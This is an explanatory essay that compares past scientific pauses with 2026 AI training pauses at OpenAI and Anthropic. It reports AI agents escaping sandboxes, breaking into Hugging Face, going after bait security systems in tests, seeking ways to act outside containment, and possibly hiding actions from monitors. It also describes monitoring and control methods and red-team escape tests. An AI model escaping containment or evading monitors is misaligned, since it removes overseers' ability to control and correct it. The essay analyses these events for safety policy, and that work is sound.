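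Laboratories therefore bore a safety tax in building costs and time, and competition soon tested whether they would accept it. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The next year a Harvard group tried to clone the human gene at Porton Down, a British military research centre with a laboratory at the highest level of containment, but came back with the rat gene because of contamination. Genentech, a young company, won the race by having chemists build the human gene from its known sequence. A gene made this way brings no unknown stretches of human DNA with it, so the work needed much less containment and was cheaper than the method that coordination had led most laboratories to use.

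NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt. By then Berg's other condition had largely been met. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH researchers also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus.

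Of the earlier pauses, the recombinant DNA pause comes closest to fitting the argument for burdensome methods. Laboratories kept coordinating after the halt ended because NIH could withhold grants from those that broke the rules. This coordination made a burdensome method usable until researchers knew more. But since the danger turned out to be small, nobody learned whether the containment would have worked against a serious one. Conditions were also unusually favourable. Paul Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that it is too late for this kind of agreement once company scientists dominate a field.

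### A pause that ended with a review procedure

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012, planning to resume after 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014 US government laboratories had accidents with anthrax and flu. That October the White House halted new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

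The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH let ten continue as exceptions. Meanwhile, a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote a study of more than 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits. The firm could compare the risks of different experiments, but it had too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate how likely any of them was to start a pandemic.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years. The Department of Health and Human Services had set up a group to review the riskiest proposals before funding them, but the experiments were no safer than before. The reviewers would ask whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and whether a less dangerous experiment could answer the same question.

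Such a review can prevent harm by rejecting bad proposals, much as Carlsmith's regulator would reject an inadequate safety case. But this one covered only research the department paid for, and the funding agencies decided which proposals to send. The group reviewed only three projects in its first few years, and critics thought it should have reviewed many more. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again while officials wrote a stricter policy. A government that can't measure a risk may still agree on a procedure for approving risky work, and that agreement can end a pause without settling the dispute that caused it.

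The pause mostly hurt the researchers whose projects stopped. No company lost a market, and a virologist who waited three years risked a rival publishing first, which is a much weaker incentive to break a pause than AI developers have.

### Germany's permanent halt

German nuclear power is Barnett's example of a temporary halt that never ended. Germany had planned to phase out its reactors, but in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Merkel suspended the extension for three months and ordered the oldest reactors to close while experts checked all the country's reactors.

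The government's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were in most respects better protected than Fukushima had been, and gave no technical reason to close them at once. A separate ethics commission, which included clergy and social scientists as well as engineers, recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament agreed that summer. Eight reactors never restarted. The last three remaining reactors closed in April 2023, a few months later than planned because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused a gas shortage.

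The owners of Germany's reactors had a method of running them that the government's safety experts broadly accepted, but the reactors were shut down anyway. Most Germans no longer wanted to accept the remaining risk, and other sources could supply the electricity. The public could also reject a safe method for AI if it had come to distrust the industry during a pause, which is why some of the published conditions for resuming AI development include public support.

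Taxpayers bore part of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out, since the government agreed in 2021 to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019) estimated the total cost at about $12 billion a year. Most of that came from 1,100 extra deaths a year caused by air pollution from the coal and gas plants that replaced the reactors. Germany could keep to its decision while France went on running reactors next door because the two countries weren't in a race. French reactors didn't threaten to leave Germany powerless against France, as a rival's superintelligence might.

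### OpenAI's first pause of 2026

The AI companies that held back work in 2026 had much more to lose to competitors, and no government ordered them to stop. Their main halts were short or partial:

| What the company halted | How long | What it wanted before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
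| OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | From about 25 September to 1 October | A repaired security gap and further attack tests |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | From November to January, or longer | Progress on security and alignment |

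OpenAI's leaders had long treated coordination and a safe method as separate needs. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for coordination among the leading developers, perhaps including a limit on how much capability could grow each year. It also called for the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which it called "an open research question".

When OpenAI learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. On 7 August it announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and slowed that model's development too. This slowdown followed from the company's own safety framework, and OpenAI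 voluntarily told the White House about it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI used the time mainly to improve containment. It separated risky work more strictly from the internet and other systems, so that a model could no longer escape by breaking a single barrier. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

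This monitoring costs roughly 20% of the computing power of whatever it monitors. If a training run spends half its computing power on generating the model's attempts, and OpenAI monitors all of them, the run needs about 10% more in total. For a developer whose effective computing power grows sixfold a year, that is a delay of

ln(1.1) / ln(6) ≈ 0.053 years,

or about 19 days. OpenAI also lost weeks of research, and experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). These are substantial costs, but OpenAI accepted them without an agreement that its competitors would do the same. Monitoring is therefore close to a competitive method, and OpenAI's use of it tells us little about whether companies would adopt one that took an extra year.

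OpenAI's competitors did not stop with it. Anthropic argued at the time that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training environments that summer. OpenAI's policy team wrote in *Pacing our model development* that the point was "not to stop progress".

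### What OpenAI had learned when it restarted

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place, and four days later announced that it would soon release Astra. OpenAI had some evidence of better alignment as well as better security. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which researchers gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after the bait in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

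That is a large improvement on a fault that had just caused real harm, but it doesn't show that the fault is gone. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time would have about a 37% chance of passing 100 independent tests, and a company might run it millions of times. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI says its monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as capabilities increase, and wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger it.

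The rules that followed Asilomar similarly relied on two safeguards, sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria. Sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run untrusted programs, are the counterpart of the laboratories, and alignment is the counterpart of the weakened bacteria. Unlike bacteria, though, a model can look for a way out. In July, OpenAI described a model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. With such a model, a failure of alignment makes a failure of containment more likely, so developers can't calculate the risk of both failing by multiplying two small probabilities, as the biologists could. The problem grows with capability, because a stronger model that tries to get out will find more ways to do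 it.

### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got out of a sandbox that was supposed to have no access to the live internet. Its task was to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using only stored copies of web pages. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines. That failed, but it then found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

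According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a staff member acknowledged the monitoring alert within three minutes, but the training run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, attributed the failure to security upgrades that had proved insufficient after the Hugging Face attack.

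OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system to look for other gaps. It also gave up training the model that had escaped, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. In a statement reported by Boston 25 News, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

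OpenAI was confident by 1 October, 11 days after the escape and only six after it announced the wider pause. In the meantime, it had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access. It reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

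This is better evidence than a week without accidents would have been, since the agents were trying to get out. But they could find only the flaws within their ability, and the training was meant to produce more capable models. The word "trivially" also allows for escape routes that take some effort. A company relying on this kind of test would have to repeat it with each stronger model and contain that model during the test.

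Outsiders had little chance to check the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. During the pause, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety nonprofit Nightingale, had asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this". OpenAI found and fixed many holes in its containment, but it didn't claim to have learned how to train a model that would never look for them.

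### Anthropic's delay and the two proposals

Anthropic delayed its next model without being prompted by an accident. On 30 November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei announced that pretraining would begin in January instead of November. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the first part, in September, had asked companies to slow capabilities so that safety measures could catch up. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, and delaying it also delays the later stages.

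Anthropic wanted the next generation of models to meet a higher standard of security and alignment than it had yet reached. It moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated clusters, where they would be harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. If Amodei is not satisfied with progress on security by January, the delay will continue.

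The condition makes this more than a fixed wait, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has met the condition. The company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier. That gave it money to absorb a delay, but also shareholders who might not want a long one.

Amodei also wants Congress to set the pace for the whole industry. His proposals include risk assessments before each training run, independent assessors working inside companies with the same access as employees, and limits on AI systems improving their successors. The law could also cap the computing power companies devote to capabilities or, as he prefers, forbid them to train and release models above a certain level until they have suitable safeguards. This is the kind of rule that the argument for costly methods requires, at least among American companies.

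Hours later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what models do.

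To measure intelligence, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A shared measure would help rivals agree on when to stop. But laboratories calculate perplexity differently, and it doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the essay also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

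Both companies are asking for help with burdens they have so far carried alone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost" and complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas this debate is public. An American law may be some way off, since Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

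The two companies' requests for common rules support the case for coordination. Their delays don't yet show that a pause can produce a safe method, because neither company was trying to find one. Each wanted enough security, monitoring and alignment for its next model. A few weeks may be a reasonable time for that, but would be far too short if the next model were a superintelligence.

### Whether people would see the harm in time

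Biologists in 1974 had to take precautions early because a harmful microbe might have been impossible to contain once it escaped. The first cases could have looked like an ordinary illness, and the microbe might have spread widely before anyone traced them to a laboratory. People usually notice a serious reactor accident much sooner, and a government can close similar reactors the same week, though contaminated land may stay unusable for decades. A country that closes safe reactors by mistake also has a few years to reopen them before their owners dismantle them.

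The AI incidents of 2026 were easier to deal with than an escaped microbe. Investigators could read records of what the agents had done, OpenAI could switch the models off, and it informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. This made it possible to pause after an accident, repair the fault and continue. During the two hours in September when nobody stopped the training run, the escaped agent did little except ask a chatbot questions. A system able to copy itself to other computers could do so in that time, and switching off the original would not remove the copies.

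Present safeguards also depend on following what a model is doing. One of the main techniques, chain-of-thought monitoring, relies on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman expects this technique to become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. He also said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security after the Hugging Face attack. Assigning more engineers to security can help repair software, but it doesn't let them read reasoning that a model hasn't written down.

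Altman and Brockman accept that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up control of the future to it. That standard is far stricter than any either company has used to restart training. There is still no common way to tell whether a model can safely help train its successor, as Business Standard notes, so in January Anthropic will have to judge its progress by its own standard.
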